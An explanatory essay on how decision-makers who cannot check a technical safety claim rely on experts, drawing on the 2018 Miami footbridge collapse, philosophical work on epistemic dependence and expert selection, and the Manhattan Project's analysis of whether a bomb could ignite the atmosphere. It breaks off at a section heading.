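# How leaders who cannot check a technical safety claim rely on experts to verify it

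## Can it be reasonable to accept a safety claim one cannot check?

People who run governments, courts and companies often have to act on technical safety claims. A technical safety claim states that a system or an action will not cause some harm, or will cause it only with a stated probability, and only specialists can assess the support for it. The decision-maker is the person who must act on the claim and answer for the result. Most decision-makers cannot verify the claim themselves, meaning that they cannot check whether the evidence and the reasoning hold. They rely instead on delegated trust, which means they accept the claim because experts they chose have verified it. Philosophers call this epistemic dependence, in which the decision-maker's reasons for believing the claim rest on reasons that someone else has and the decision-maker lacks.

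In March 2018 a contractor was building a footbridge for Florida International University across an eight-lane road in Miami. Cracks, some three to four inches deep, had opened near one end of the concrete span. ENR, an engineering trade magazine, reports that a manager at FIGG, the firm that designed the bridge, twice told the contractor on March 13 that the cracking was not a safety issue. On the morning of March 15 the designers again said there was "no safety concern," this time in a presentation to the university, the state transportation department, the contractor and the construction inspectors. The span fell that afternoon while a crew was tightening steel rods inside the cracked part of the truss. *Pedestrian Bridge Collapse Over SW 8th Street* (2019), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, states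 that six of the eight lanes were open at the time. The collapse killed one worker and five people in vehicles and injured ten others.

Suppose a university administrator who never studied structures is at that meeting. She is fictional, though the meeting was real. She sees photographs of the cracks, hears the engineers' conclusion and perhaps gets a page of figures she cannot interpret. Would it be reasonable for her to believe the engineers?

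### From the claim to the decision

Four steps connect the designers' calculations to the safety of the traffic under the bridge: someone makes a claim, someone verifies it, someone reports the result, and someone decides what to do. Trust can fail at any of these steps.

A safety claim can be wrong without anyone lying, because incompetence about even one joint is enough to make it wrong. Construction Business Owner (2019) reported that investigators found FIGG had miscalculated both the load on the critical joint and the joint's capacity to bear it, and that they named those errors as the probable cause of the collapse.

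Verification ought to catch such errors, but Louis Berger, the outside firm that reviewed the design, missed them. The NTSB judged the review incomplete and the firm unqualified. A checker can also fail through dishonesty, by signing for work nobody did or covering for a colleague. The official statement of probable cause lists errors and omissions, not lies, but an administrator who sees only a signature cannot tell a mistake from dishonesty.

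Honest and able people can produce a misleading summary, because conditions and doubts get left out on the way to the meeting. In Miami, people at the meeting heard that there was no safety concern. Yet the repair plan, according to investigators quoted in the Miami Herald, put workers on the bridge "without identifying the origin of the distress." A layperson can understand "We don't know why it is cracking," which is a very different message from being told that there is no safety concern.

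The decision can go wrong even when everything before it is sound, if the expert answered a different question. The meeting dealt with the cracks and the retensioning of the rods, but the question that mattered to drivers was whether cars should pass underneath in the meantime. Someone without an engineering degree could have raised it. None of the other parties in the room used its authority to close the road, according to Equipment World's *NTSB*, a trade-press account of the findings.

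### Hardwig's argument

Much of the later debate about whether the administrator may believe the engineers at all goes back to an argument by the philosopher Hardwig (1985) in *Epistemic Dependence*. Suppose an expert, A, has evidence for *p*, the claim that the span will hold while the crew works on it, and a layperson, B, has none. B may still know that A trained for years and has carried out the kind of inquiry that turns up evidence about *p*. In Hardwig's formula, B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe *p*. Hardwig concludes that B then has good reasons to believe *p*, even if B has made no inquiry, could never learn to make one, cannot judge A's evidence and perhaps cannot even follow it.

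This is an odd kind of reason, as Hardwig admits, because it is evidence about A rather than about the bridge. When B learns that A has done the calculations, the case for *p* gets no stronger, since A's evidence is the same as before. B may therefore rely on someone who relies on someone else, but only if the last person in the chain has the evidence for *p*.

The main reason to call B's belief rational is that the alternative looks absurd. A complex society has far more knowledge than any of its members can check. If belief on authority were irrational, most of what its members believe would be irrational, and they would become less rational as the society's knowledge grew. This would be true even of researchers, who take most of their colleagues' results on trust (Hardwig's example, to which he returned in 1991, is a physics paper with 99 authors). B could escape her dependence on one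 expert by studying the subject herself, but if she tried to do this for every subject, she would end up with crude and untested beliefs about nearly everything.

Hardwig argues that B would still depend on experts if she got a second opinion, though it might refine her dependence in a useful way. The second opinion lengthens the formula, because B now relies on a third person, C, to vouch for A, and she can check C's grounds no better than A's. In the Miami chain, the reviewing firm took the place of C, and the administrator was no better able to judge the reviewer than to judge the designer.

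Hardwig also grants that B can have good reasons to believe *p* when *p* is false, and even when A has no good reasons to believe it. That seems to describe the administrator. She could have been blameless in believing the engineers, but her belief would have protected nobody, because the people whose word she ultimately relied on had not found out what was causing the cracks. Having good reasons to believe them would settle whether we should criticize her, but the bridge could still fail.

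Hardwig's most demanding claim concerns a layperson who has an objection. She may raise it, but only the experts can judge it, and if they reject it she may have to accept that it is a bad objection even though it still seems good to her. He allows her to refuse to defer if the expert has an interest in the outcome, is lying, won't admit a mistake, is covering for peers or is giving way to pressure from the field. These suspicions matter more for her than for the expert's colleagues, who can test a biased person's argument on its merits. In Miami these exceptions left a layperson little reason to defer, because the designers were judging their own design. Where experts disagree and ranking them doesn't settle the question, Hardwig thinks she must either suspend belief or choose on grounds that are admittedly not rational.

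Kappel (2014), in *Believing on Trust*, doubts that the formula needs much defense. The version about knowledge is close to trivial: if B knows that A knows *p*, B can infer *p*, since nobody can know a falsehood. The harder and more common case is when B has no good evidence that A did the work properly and no sign to the contrary. Kappel suggests that trust can still ground a justified belief if it is a disposition that discriminates between sources and responds to defeaters (reasons that would undermine a claim or cut it off from its evidence). The administrator could plainly see one possible defeater, the cracks, but philosophers disagree about whether she may count them.

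### Whether the listener's own reasons still count

On the most permissive view, every listener has a default right to believe what people tell her. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, attributes this view to Tyler Burge and Richard Foley. In Burge's version, a person may accept whatever someone presents to her as true if she understands it and has no stronger reason against it, even if she has no experience of how reliable speakers are. The view is motivated by fear of skepticism. Nobody has personally checked enough testimony to prove that it is reliable, so without such a default we might have to give up most of what we have learned from others.

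The administrator understands the sentence "there is no safety concern," so on this view she has a default right to believe it. That right is enough for directions to the station, but whether she should believe the claim about the bridge depends on what counts as a stronger reason against it. Goldman points out that this default also doesn't help when experts disagree. If an inspector at the table had called the bridge dangerous, the administrator would have had a default right to believe either claim, but she could not have believed both.

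Goldman leaves open whether the default right exists, but argues that what we learn about a speaker can strengthen it or wipe it out. If a stranger in the street asserts a sophisticated mathematical proposition, it matters whether the stranger is a mathematics professor or a nine-year-old. If you sit in a parked car with your eyes shut while somebody describes the passing traffic, you may well believe the descriptions until you open your eyes and see that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. Goldman calls this indirect evidence, because it is about the experts rather than the technical question, and he distinguishes five kinds. The designers in Miami had the professor's credentials, but on the cause of the cracks they were closer to the blindfolded speaker. The administrator could have discovered this by asking them what the cause was.

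Goldman thinks Hardwig makes the layperson's trust in experts "blind," and so allows a kind of skepticism to return. Hardwig did use that word in 1991, but the objection fits his 1985 argument less well, because there the layperson must have good reasons to believe that the expert has good reasons. Hardwig doesn't explain in any detail where the layperson gets them.

On a stricter view, which philosophers call preemption, once B has found a real authority, the authority's word should replace B's other reasons, including B's own view of the evidence, rather than be weighed alongside them. Keren, in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*, supports this view by looking at which criticisms make sense. If I tell you to take something on a doctor's authority, I can't then blame you for failing to weigh the evidence yourself. On Keren's account, trust in general works this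 way, so parents who fill the house with hidden cameras do not trust the babysitter.

For safety claims, the important part of Keren's account is the condition that the administrator must have grounds for thinking that the engineer has good reasons. An expert cannot create reasons for belief the way a practical authority creates reasons for action, as the law does when it tells everyone to drive on the left. If the engineer has no good reason to think that the span will hold, the engineer's word gives the administrator only a misleading reason to believe it. Nor is it enough that the engineer is less likely to be wrong than she is. Someone who defers to a confused student because the student is slightly less confused does not acquire a justified belief. *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* (2025) adds that authority is narrower than expertise. A person can be an expert on concrete bridges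 and still lack authority on one particular joint, if their belief about that joint is not well founded.

Grundmann argues in *Preemptive Authority* that B should set her own reasons aside entirely, not just give them less weight, because the expert has normally considered her evidence already. If she weighs it again on top of the expert's verdict, she counts it twice or weighs it badly, and any move away from the expert's view is probably a mistake. The argument fails if B has reason to think that she knows something the expert doesn't, that the expert is drawing on considerations from outside the field, or that the same evidence permits more than one rational answer.

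This view has an uncomfortable result in the Miami case. Because the designers had seen the cracks, the administrator would have to set aside her alarm at the photographs, even though it was correct. Grundmann discusses a similar objection from Jennifer Lackey, that someone who has set her own reasons aside seems to have no grounds for rejecting an absurd instruction, such as a doctor's order to take 4,000 pills an hour. He replies that preemption removes only reasons from within the expert's field. Someone who defers can still use what she knows about other experts' opinions, contradictions in what she has heard, and findings from other disciplines. So although the administrator may not argue from how bad the cracks look, she may ask who outside the firm has checked the repair plan. Nobody had, and investigators counted the failure to get an independent review of that plan among the contributing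 causes. Grundmann (2026) defends the view at book length in *Expert Authority and the Limits of Critical Thinking* and presents it as compatible with public scrutiny of experts. He is probably right if the scrutiny consists of questions like this one.

Even so, Keren gives a leader a reason not to discard her own judgment. Keren is criticizing a book by the philosopher Linda Zagzebski, who borrows an argument from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. Suppose all you know about a financial adviser is that she makes fewer mistakes than you do about whether to sell some shares. If you sometimes overrule her, your accuracy falls below hers, so you should never overrule her. Keren objects that belief offers a third option, suspending judgment.

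Suppose, using invented figures, that the engineer is right in 90 cases out of 100 and the administrator in 60, and that their errors are unrelated. If the administrator always follows the engineer, she makes ten errors. If she follows the engineer only when her own hunch agrees, and otherwise suspends judgment, she makes four. But she then suspends judgment in 42 cases, and the engineer was right in 36 of them. If each suspension means a delay, the second policy is better when an error is more than seven times as bad as a delay. Keren notes in a footnote that Raz's argument succeeds if we do not care more about one type of mistake than about the other, but we do care more about one type when the claim concerns a cracked span over a busy road.

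### Believing the engineer and following the engineer

The administrator had to decide not only what to believe but also whether to do what the engineers wanted. *Judging Expert Trustworthiness* (Bennett, 2022) distinguishes epistemic trust, which is believing something because an expert says so, from recommendation trust, which is believing, because an expert says so, that one should do something.

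Bennett's main example is a 43-year-old woman with breast cancer who has recently divorced and gone back to work. Her doctor explains the treatments and recommends surgery, radiation and chemotherapy. The chemotherapy will cause months of great discomfort. She can believe everything the doctor says about the tumor and still not accept the recommendation, without any mistake in her reasoning, because the doctor may not have considered what the job means to her. To follow the advice on trust, she needs grounds for thinking that the doctor has good reason to believe it serves her values. The doctor doesn't have to share those values, only to understand them and advise accordingly.

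One objection is that values also influence experts' statements. An epidemiologist who builds a forecast has to decide whether overestimating infections would be worse than underestimating them. Bennett accepts this but still distinguishes trusting the forecast from trusting the policy, since a person can agree with the caution in the forecast and reject the policy that the experts draw from it. That person may think the experts have picked the wrong means to a shared goal or overlooked people in her position.

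Safety claims combine facts with value judgments. "This is not a safety issue" includes a judgment about how much danger is acceptable, and to whom, even though it is phrased as a plain fact. The administrator can leave it to the engineers to estimate how likely a collapse is and what it would do, and then decide herself whether the road stays open.

### How reliable the expert has to be

Once she has those two answers, the minimum test is arithmetic. She should proceed only if

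benefit > probability of harm × loss.

The benefit is what the leader gains by going ahead now instead of stopping to check. The probability is the chance of harm in the cases this expert has judged safe. The highest probability she can tolerate is the benefit divided by the loss, so it falls as the loss grows.

In an example with made-up figures, an engineer passes some cracked spans as safe, and one in 100 of those fails. In the first case, the span is still in the yard where the contractor cast it, with nobody near. Going ahead without an outside review saves $100,000. A failure would waste $2 million of concrete and steel, so the expected loss is $20,000. The leader should go ahead, because the saving is larger, and could do so with any engineer who was wrong less than one time in 20.

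If the same span crosses an open road, the saving is still $100,000, but a collapse costs $80 million, counting the deaths, the injuries and the bridge. The expected loss is then $800,000, eight times the saving, and the highest acceptable failure rate drops to one in 800. The engineer is as reliable as before, so it is still reasonable to believe that the span will hold, since it does 99 times in 100, but it is not reasonable to let people drive under it.

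The engineer's record also could not easily show that the stricter standard had been met. To be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below one in 800, the leader would need about 2,400 comparable cases without a failure, and nobody has approved that many cracked concrete trusses. She can, however, reduce the potential loss without any engineering knowledge. Closing the road would protect drivers, though the crew on the bridge would still be at risk. If that brings the loss down to $20 million, the highest acceptable failure rate rises to one in 200. This engineer still does not meet that standard, so she should also wait for the outside review.

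## How can a non-expert tell which experts to trust?

Suppose the Miami administrator waits for the outside review, and the reviewer tells her to close the road, but the designers still say the span is safe. She cannot check either set of calculations, and she can no longer just believe the engineers, because they disagree. Goldman's 2001 paper is about people in this position. It discusses five kinds of evidence: how the experts argue, how many other experts agree with each of them, how people who evaluate experts rate them, what the experts stand to gain, and how often they have been right before.

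### Arguments, allies, credentials and interests

The administrator could start by having the two engineers argue in front of her. Many of their statements will be what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that she cannot tell whether they are true, as opposed to exoteric statements, which an outsider can check. For example, she cannot check the load on the joint or whether that figure shows that the span will hold. But she can still see whether each side answers the other's points. If the reviewer answers every point the designers make, and the designers never answer the reviewer's, Goldman thinks the administrator may infer that the reviewer probably knows more.

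In 2011, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson imagined a case where a non-expert can easily tell whom to trust. Someone who denies evolution says that there are no transitional fossils between species. A paleontologist names six, running from a four-legged land animal towards modern whales. The denier repeats that there are none. Even a listener who knows nothing about whales can see that the denier hasn't answered the paleontologist's evidence.

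Arguing well is not reliable evidence of expertise. Goldman warns that a quick, smooth answer may show only that a lawyer has coached the witness. The philosopher Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, expects a well-prepared debater to outshine a real expert every time, unless the expert also debates well. With safety claims, the honest answer to why a part is cracking may be "we don't know," which sounds weaker than a fluent wrong answer. A leader would do better to ask for written replies, where speed doesn't matter, and look for questions that nobody has answered.

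If three more engineers side with the designers, whether that should make her more confident in the designers' claim depends on how they came to agree. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Someone who has already considered the guru's opinion gets no further evidence from theirs, however many followers there are. Another engineer's agreement is evidence only if that engineer would have been less likely to agree had the designers been wrong. Goldman describes two ways this can happen. The engineer may have done separate calculations, or may have checked the designers' reasoning for faults and found none. So she can ask each engineer what they did that might have led them to disagree, and give little weight to the agreement of anyone who only read the summary.

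Levy thinks judging independence is harder than this suggests, because good experts depend on each other all the time. A biologist accepts the theory of evolution partly on trust and ignores some lines of research because colleagues have abandoned them. The healthy amount of dependence varies by field, and an outsider would have to know the field to judge it.

Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, since a licensing body certifies people who have mastered the methods it considers basic. The administrator would look at the reviewer's license, experience with this type of bridge and reputation among other engineers. These checks are easy, and they might have mattered in Miami, where the NTSB later judged the reviewing firm unqualified. Credentials are less helpful in a long public dispute, because both sides can usually find an expert with impressive ones. Levy mentions Frederick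 Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, who allied himself with people casting doubt on mainstream science.

An expert's interests are often the easiest thing for an outsider to find out. Goldman cites a 1999 study in which Friedberg and colleagues reviewed published economic analyses of new cancer drugs. They found unfavorable conclusions in 38 percent of the analyses sponsored by nonprofit organizations and 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. Some of that gap may exist because companies pay for studies of drugs they already expect to do well, so it doesn't measure dishonesty. It is still a good reason to ask who paid for an analysis.

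Knowing what an expert has at stake is less useful when everyone has something at stake. The designers want their design to be sound, and the reviewer may fear a lawsuit more than a needless road closure. Goldman worries most about a bias shared by an entire field. Critics suspected such a bias when particle physicists at CERN, the European physics laboratory, assessed the safety of their own collider. The colleagues and rating bodies an outsider would consult would then share the bias too.

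### The eclipse and the brake pads

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence a novice can get. But if the administrator can't judge what engineers say, it is unclear how she could know which of their past statements were right.

His answer is that outsiders can sometimes check a statement later even if they can't check it when it is made. In 2000, ordinary people had no way of knowing whether there would be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. If someone repeatedly gets such predictions right, outsiders can conclude that the person has a method they lack, even if they don't know what it is. Luck is an unlikely explanation when there are many possible answers, as when a doctor picks the medicine that works out of tens of thousands. Once outsiders have verified a few experts in this way, they have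 some reason to trust the people those experts trained or vouch for.

Goldman admits that a juror can't leave the courtroom to collect the witnesses' track records. Levy questions what a track record is evidence of. If your brakes work after a mechanic replaces the pads, the mechanic evidently knows how to replace pads, but you still don't know whether the old ones needed replacing. Safety advice is often like this. If the administrator closes the road and the bridge stands, she may never learn whether the closure was necessary. If she leaves the road open and nothing happens, the designers get credit for a correct prediction, even if the bridge nearly collapsed.

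### When everyone can see the records

Complete, accurate and public track records would reduce these problems, but Huang, using a computer model in *Track Records*, finds that relying on perfect records can still make a community of scientists less accurate.

The scientists in the model are trying to work out how often a biased coin lands heads. There are six possibilities, from never to always in steps of 20 percentage points. At each step every scientist tosses the coin once and revises the probability they give to each possibility. They are not equally good at this, since each makes random errors of a size that differs from person to person. Each then blends the result with the opinions of colleagues:

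new belief = c × own updated belief + (1 − c) × average belief of the chosen colleagues.

Each scientist's weight *c* is a random number between 0 and 1 that stays fixed. The chosen colleagues are those with the best track records, and they make up 5 to 50 percent of the community, depending on the scientist.

A track record is the average score of a scientist's past forecasts, where each forecast scores

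1 − (forecast chance of heads − result)²,

and the result is 1 for heads and 0 for tails. A scientist who forecasts a 30 percent chance of heads scores 0.91 if the coin lands tails and 0.51 if it lands heads. Everybody can see everybody's record.

Huang ran the model 600 times for 100 steps and compared it with a version in which the scientists rated each other but relied only on their own tosses. On average, the scientists who listened to their best-performing colleagues ended up less accurate than those who listened to nobody. The community also became much worse at recognizing its own experts, because the number of people who consulted a scientist was much less closely linked to that scientist's accuracy.

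Early on, a good track record is mostly luck. The lucky scientists attract followers, their errors spread, and opinions converge. After that, even a long record does little to distinguish one scientist from another, because someone who puts the chance of heads at 70 percent and someone who puts it at 72 percent will score almost the same.

Accuracy improved greatly in Huang's model when the scientists had to wait until the 51st toss before consulting anyone. Letting half of them choose colleagues at random helped only a little, because some then listened to people who were often wrong. Huang also discusses a similar model by Bruner and Holman with a much more hopeful result. In that model, scientists learn slowly whom to consult, see only the results of colleagues they have consulted, and can change how many they rely on.

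The scientists in Huang's model all gather their own data, so the model doesn't describe a complete novice choosing between two engineers. But it is relevant to the shortcut she is likely to take, which is to ask engineers whom they most admire. If engineers settled on their favorites early, she may learn little from that prestige about who is right. She should ask how many forecasts an expert's reputation rests on, and whether other people were already copying the expert when they made their own forecasts.

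### Cognitive islands and rare catastrophes

For some claims, there may never be a useful track record. In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, Nguyen calls a field a cognitive island if only experts in it can tell who the experts are. A field is an island only if it has no test whose result an outsider can read and no link to another field that has one.

Nguyen calls a field an island if outsiders can't judge its results, either directly or through another field that relies on it. Aeronautical engineering is not an island, since anyone can see that planes rarely fall out of the sky. Outsiders can't tell a good result in particle physics from a bad one, but nuclear engineers rely on particle physics, and anyone can see that reactors run and bombs explode. This gives outsiders an indirect reason to trust the physicists. Nguyen's most likely candidates for true islands are morality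 and aesthetics. He also describes near-islands, which he calls cognitive swamps, where tests exist but are too difficult or obscure for outsiders to use in time. He suggests high-end finance before the mortgage crash as an example.

In fields where it takes expertise to recognize an expert, which Nguyen calls cognitive islands, people can go wrong without being lazy or dishonest. Someone whose judgment is slightly off will pick advisers whose judgment is off in the same direction, and their advice will make the original error worse. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber. He thinks experts can still be useful in these fields, because a person with some competence, unlike a complete novice, can notice when an adviser keeps raising points that she had missed but accepts once she hears them.

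The record of a rare catastrophe itself is nearly useless for choosing between experts. Suppose, with invented figures, that one engineer puts the chance of disaster at a new kind of plant at one in 1,000 a year, and another puts it at one in a million. The chance of a century without a disaster is about 90 percent if the first engineer is right and 99.99 percent if the second is. So after 100 years without a disaster, an outsider would have almost no more reason to believe one engineer than the other, although their estimates differ by a factor of 1,000.

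Outsiders can judge experts on rare disasters better when the experts' claims are linked to more frequent events. An airline can't wait for crashes to judge its engineers, but engines and sensors fail often enough to test what the engineers say about them, and large fleets fly so often that even rare accidents leave a record. Claims about such systems are fairly close to what Nguyen calls the mainland, where non-experts can test expertise. The link is weaker when the danger comes from parts interacting in ways nobody has seen, and weakest when the claim concerns conditions that no working machine has ever reached. A running reactor is good evidence that physicists understand reactors, but much poorer evidence that they understand energies no reactor produces. How well an outsider can test the experts behind a catastrophe claim therefore depends less on their field than on how far the claim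 goes beyond what the field has tested.

A decision-maker can sometimes test experts by asking for predictions she can check herself. The administrator could ask both engineers to write down how long and how deep the cracks will be in two days, then measure the cracks with a ruler. The more accurate forecast would give her some evidence of which engineer better understands them. But it is only one forecast, and that engineer could still be wrong about the collapse.

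### What members of the public do

Anderson thinks ordinary citizens can do most of this, and her defense of the idea that voters can judge policies that rest on science depends on it. She thinks they need only a high school education and, in words Levy quotes, "a simple Google search." She ranks sources from laypeople at the bottom, through people with general science degrees, scientists in other fields and active researchers, to the leaders of the field at the top. She says citizens should give less credit to anyone who has a conflict of interest or a history of misconduct, refuses to share data or avoids peer review. They should suspend judgment until trustworthy experts reach a consensus, and then accept it.

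Critics reply that the information Anderson wants people to use is hard to find and interpret. High school doesn't teach people to spot fabricated data or judge whether a survey of experts sampled them fairly, and in a sudden emergency there may be no surveys to read. In 2015, for example, Ghana's drug regulator approved trials of an Ebola vaccine. The Ghana Academy of Arts and Sciences, whose members also included people who knew about clinical trials, objected that the trials were unsafe. Both spoke as institutions, so nobody could rank the individual scientists behind the statements. Most people heard about the dispute from newspapers and local radio, along with a rumor that the trials were meant to spread the disease.

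Lack of information isn't the only obstacle, as Güngör, Ballantyne and Celniker (2026) show in *Politics matter more than credentials in laypeople’s judgments of expertise*. They ran three studies with 2,482 adults recruited online. In the first, 208 people rated how much each of 18 attributes mattered in deciding whether someone was an expert, and gave little weight to the expert's politics.

In the second study, 498 people read short biographies of invented experts on six topics, including skin care, the stock market and police brutality. The researchers varied seven attributes independently. Having studied the topic for a long time raised trust by 0.54 standard deviations, a relevant degree by 0.53 and recognition from other experts by 0.41. Poorer signals raised it less, by 0.16 for personal experience, 0.11 for an Ivy League degree and 0.09 for a large public following. People seem to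 weigh credentials quite sensibly when they don't know an expert's opinions.

In the third study, 1,776 people who had said whether they were pro-choice or pro-life read a biography of a researcher with a best-selling book on abortion. Some read that the researcher had a medical degree and a long publication record, and others that the researcher had a degree in mechanical engineering and had studied the subject for three years. The biography also described the researcher as pro-choice or pro-life, or gave no view. Both qualifications and views affected trust, but views had more than twice the effect (0.195 against 0.075 on generalized eta squared, which measures the share of variation in trust associated with each factor).

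| Researcher | Average trust, out of 7 |
|---|---|
| Less qualified, shares the reader's view | 5.05 |
| Highly qualified, view unknown | 4.92 |
| Highly qualified, holds the opposite view | 4.01 |
| Less qualified, view unknown | 3.98 |

A researcher who shared the reader's view made up for having the wrong degree, while one who held the opposite view lost the benefit of having the right degree. There was no evidence that either camp was more biased. Readers also rated a researcher's academic background as more relevant when the researcher agreed with them, even though the degree was the same. This is worrying for anyone who plans to rely on a checklist, because people may fill it in to suit an expert they already like.

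The researchers chose abortion because most people already have an opinion on it, and they made the gap in qualifications unusually wide. They think expertise might prevail on less politically contested topics, and a cracked bridge is surely one of those. But *Epistemic spillovers* (Marks, Copland and colleagues, 2019) found that people thought those who shared their politics were better even at a task unrelated to politics, and turned to them for help even when others were more accurate.

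Both experiments tested members of the public. A minister choosing an adviser has more practice and more to lose. But everyone on the minister's shortlist probably has the right degree, so credentials will matter less in choosing between them, and political sympathy may well matter more.

### Is a leader any better placed?

Levy concludes that philosophers should give up trying to solve the problem as Goldman posed it. He agrees that Goldman's five kinds of evidence are the right ones and that people use them, but he argues that using them well in a persistent dispute takes the expertise that a novice lacks. To decide whether a consensus formed in the right way, or whether a particular grant distorts research, a novice has to judge a question inside the field. Experts are unreliable when they judge such questions outside their own field, and a novice has even less to go on.

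Levy argues that people use the criteria to extend trust they already have. If you trust the major universities, you trust the people they vouch for. Climate skeptics reason the same way but trust different institutions, so telling them to check credentials more carefully won't help. The criteria work for people who already trust the right sources. For everyone else, Levy would rather improve the signals they encounter, for example by making genuine experts more visible than charlatans.

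Levy is writing about the resources of "the average conscientious person," but a leader has more. She may be unable to judge how far two existing opinions depend on each other, but she can order a new one from a second firm, giving it the drawings and withholding the first firm's answer. Both firms may still repeat an error from the same textbook, but neither will have copied the other. A university with a contract can demand an expert's record, which a juror can't do. The leader can pay the reviewer the same fee whatever the verdict. She can also hire an engineer to read both reports, and Levy grants in a footnote that choosing between two answers arguably takes less expertise than working one out.

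His argument also depends on the kind of dispute. He says that if track records could settle a persistent controversy, people would already have used them. That is persuasive about climate change, which people have fought over for decades, but much less so about a claim that someone raises at a morning meeting and leaders must decide on by the afternoon. In Miami, for example, nobody had obtained an independent review of the repair plan, so the simplest check was still available.

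Levy is right about where the leader has to begin. As Hardwig argued about second opinions, each expert she adds lengthens the chain of people she depends on. With bridges, the chain can end at something she can see, such as a firm's bridges that have stood for decades. On a cognitive island, the chain never reaches anything she can check herself, so a bigger budget only lets her hire more people she has to trust.

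A leader's staff may tell her what they think she wants to hear, and she can keep commissioning reviews until she gets one she likes, which a lone citizen can't afford to do. She is better placed than Levy's novice only if she chooses the reviewers and sets their questions before she knows what they will say.

Checking a claim takes time even for those with the authority to question officials. Ghana's parliament used a power that radio listeners lacked and summoned the health minister, who said that the vaccines had gone through the required approvals but that officials had not consulted people thoroughly enough. Parliament suspended the trials and approved them five months later, but by then they had lost momentum, and they never took place.

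## Why did the leaders of the Manhattan Project accept that the bomb would not ignite the atmosphere?

In the summer of 1942, a few physicists in California were planning an atomic bomb, which would get its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei. One of them asked whether the heat might also start fusion, in which light nuclei join and release energy, in the nitrogen of the air, and whether the reaction might then spread around the world. They had to judge the risk at temperatures that no machine had ever reached. The Manhattan Project, the American program to build the bomb, went ahead and exploded the first one in the New Mexico desert on July 16, 1945, in a test called Trinity. The air did not ignite, but it would not have ignited even if the project's leaders had merely guessed that the test was safe, so whether they were right to go ahead depends on what they knew beforehand.

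### From Berkeley to Trinity

J. Robert Oppenheimer, who later ran the laboratory that designed the bomb, led the discussions at Berkeley in July 1942. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) lists Hans Bethe, Edward Teller and Emil Konopinski among those present. The group was also considering a hydrogen bomb, in which an atomic bomb would set off fusion in deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. In a 1991 interview, whose transcript Horgan printed in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe recalled that Teller came to the office one day and asked why the bomb wouldn't also set off a reaction in the air, since two nitrogen nuclei could collide, turn into carbon and oxygen, and release a lot of energy.

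In the summer of 1942, Oppenheimer took the idea seriously enough to visit his superior, Arthur Compton, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago. Wiescher and Langanke (2024) write in *Manhattan Project astrophysics* that he went by train from Berkeley and that Compton drove him to a vacation home on a lake in Michigan. (Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* wrongly dates the trip to July 1943 and has him leave from Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory, which did not yet exist when he made the trip.) Compton recalled in a 1956 memoir that the two men decided they needed further experiments to confirm that the air could not ignite.

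While Oppenheimer was in Michigan, Bethe worked on the problem and found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely." He was well qualified to judge, having worked out the main fusion reactions in the sun three years earlier. In 1982 he said that he hadn't believed in the danger "from the first minute" and that he had found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculations. By his account, Teller soon agreed with him, and so did Oppenheimer when he returned. None of these accounts gives the exact date of the trip or of Bethe's calculation, and most of the story comes from recollections decades later.

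At Los Alamos, Teller gave the problem to Konopinski, who studied it in more detail. Bethe said that this work settled the question and that everything was "absolutely clear" before the test. At Trinity, Bethe worried only that the device that started the chain reaction might fail. The physicist Enrico Fermi offered to take bets on whether the bomb would ignite the atmosphere, but Bethe took this as a joke to relieve the tension.

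### Why the air cools faster than it burns

Nuclei carry a positive charge and repel each other, so they fuse only if they collide at great speed, which requires a very hot gas. If some nitrogen nuclei do fuse, the fragments fly off and heat the nuclei around them, and this could cause more fusion. But some of the energy passes to electrons, which give off x-rays as they swerve past the nuclei. Air is transparent to those x-rays, so they carry the energy away. The reaction can keep going only if

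energy released by fusion per second > energy lost as radiation per second.

Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin compared the two rates in a secret Los Alamos report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, usually known by its number, LA-602. They called the ratio of the two the safety factor:

safety factor = rate of energy loss ÷ rate of energy production.

The hot air cools if the factor is above 1 but could go on burning if it is below 1. The factor gets smaller as the air gets hotter, and its lowest value is about 1.6, according to the abstract, as transcribed in Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?*

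The factor of 1.6, a thin margin, applies just above a temperature of 10 million electronvolts, or about 116 billion degrees Celsius. Wiescher and Langanke say that the bombs heated the air to only a few million degrees, where the factor is far larger. The hot region would also have to be big, because fast fragments would escape from a small one with their energy. LA-602 considers a ball of air 57 meters in radius. By a rough calculation, heating the nuclei in that ball to the dangerous temperature would take about a million times the energy of the Trinity explosion, even if no energy were lost.

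Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists deliberately overestimated the rate. They wrote that where the facts were uncertain, the policy should be one of "exaggerating the dangers." They assumed that two nuclei would react whenever they touched, and that each reaction would release 17.7 million electronvolts, the energy of the most energetic outcome. In one version of the calculation, they also ignored the repulsion between nuclei, so that slow nuclei reacted as easily as fast ones.

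LA-602 assumed a pessimistically high fusion rate, so it could reach a conclusion without knowing the true one. If fusion happens half as often as assumed, the air is safer than calculated, and the lowest safety factor is 3.2 rather than 1.6. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, says that ignition had looked possible in 1942 only because Teller's assumptions were so pessimistic. LA-602 also uses pessimistic assumptions but finds that the air still would not burn, which is much better evidence of safety than a calculation that depends on an optimistic guess.

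Exaggerating the fusion rate did not protect against errors in estimating the energy losses. If the three physicists had overestimated the radiation by more than 60 percent, the true safety factor at the highest temperatures would have been below 1. They also found that in a large fireball, x-rays would collide with hot electrons and carry off still more energy. But they could calculate only for the kinds of burning they had thought of. They allowed for a "distant possibility" that the air might burn in some less simple way, and called for more work because the argument was complex and lacked good experimental support.

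### What existed on paper in July 1945

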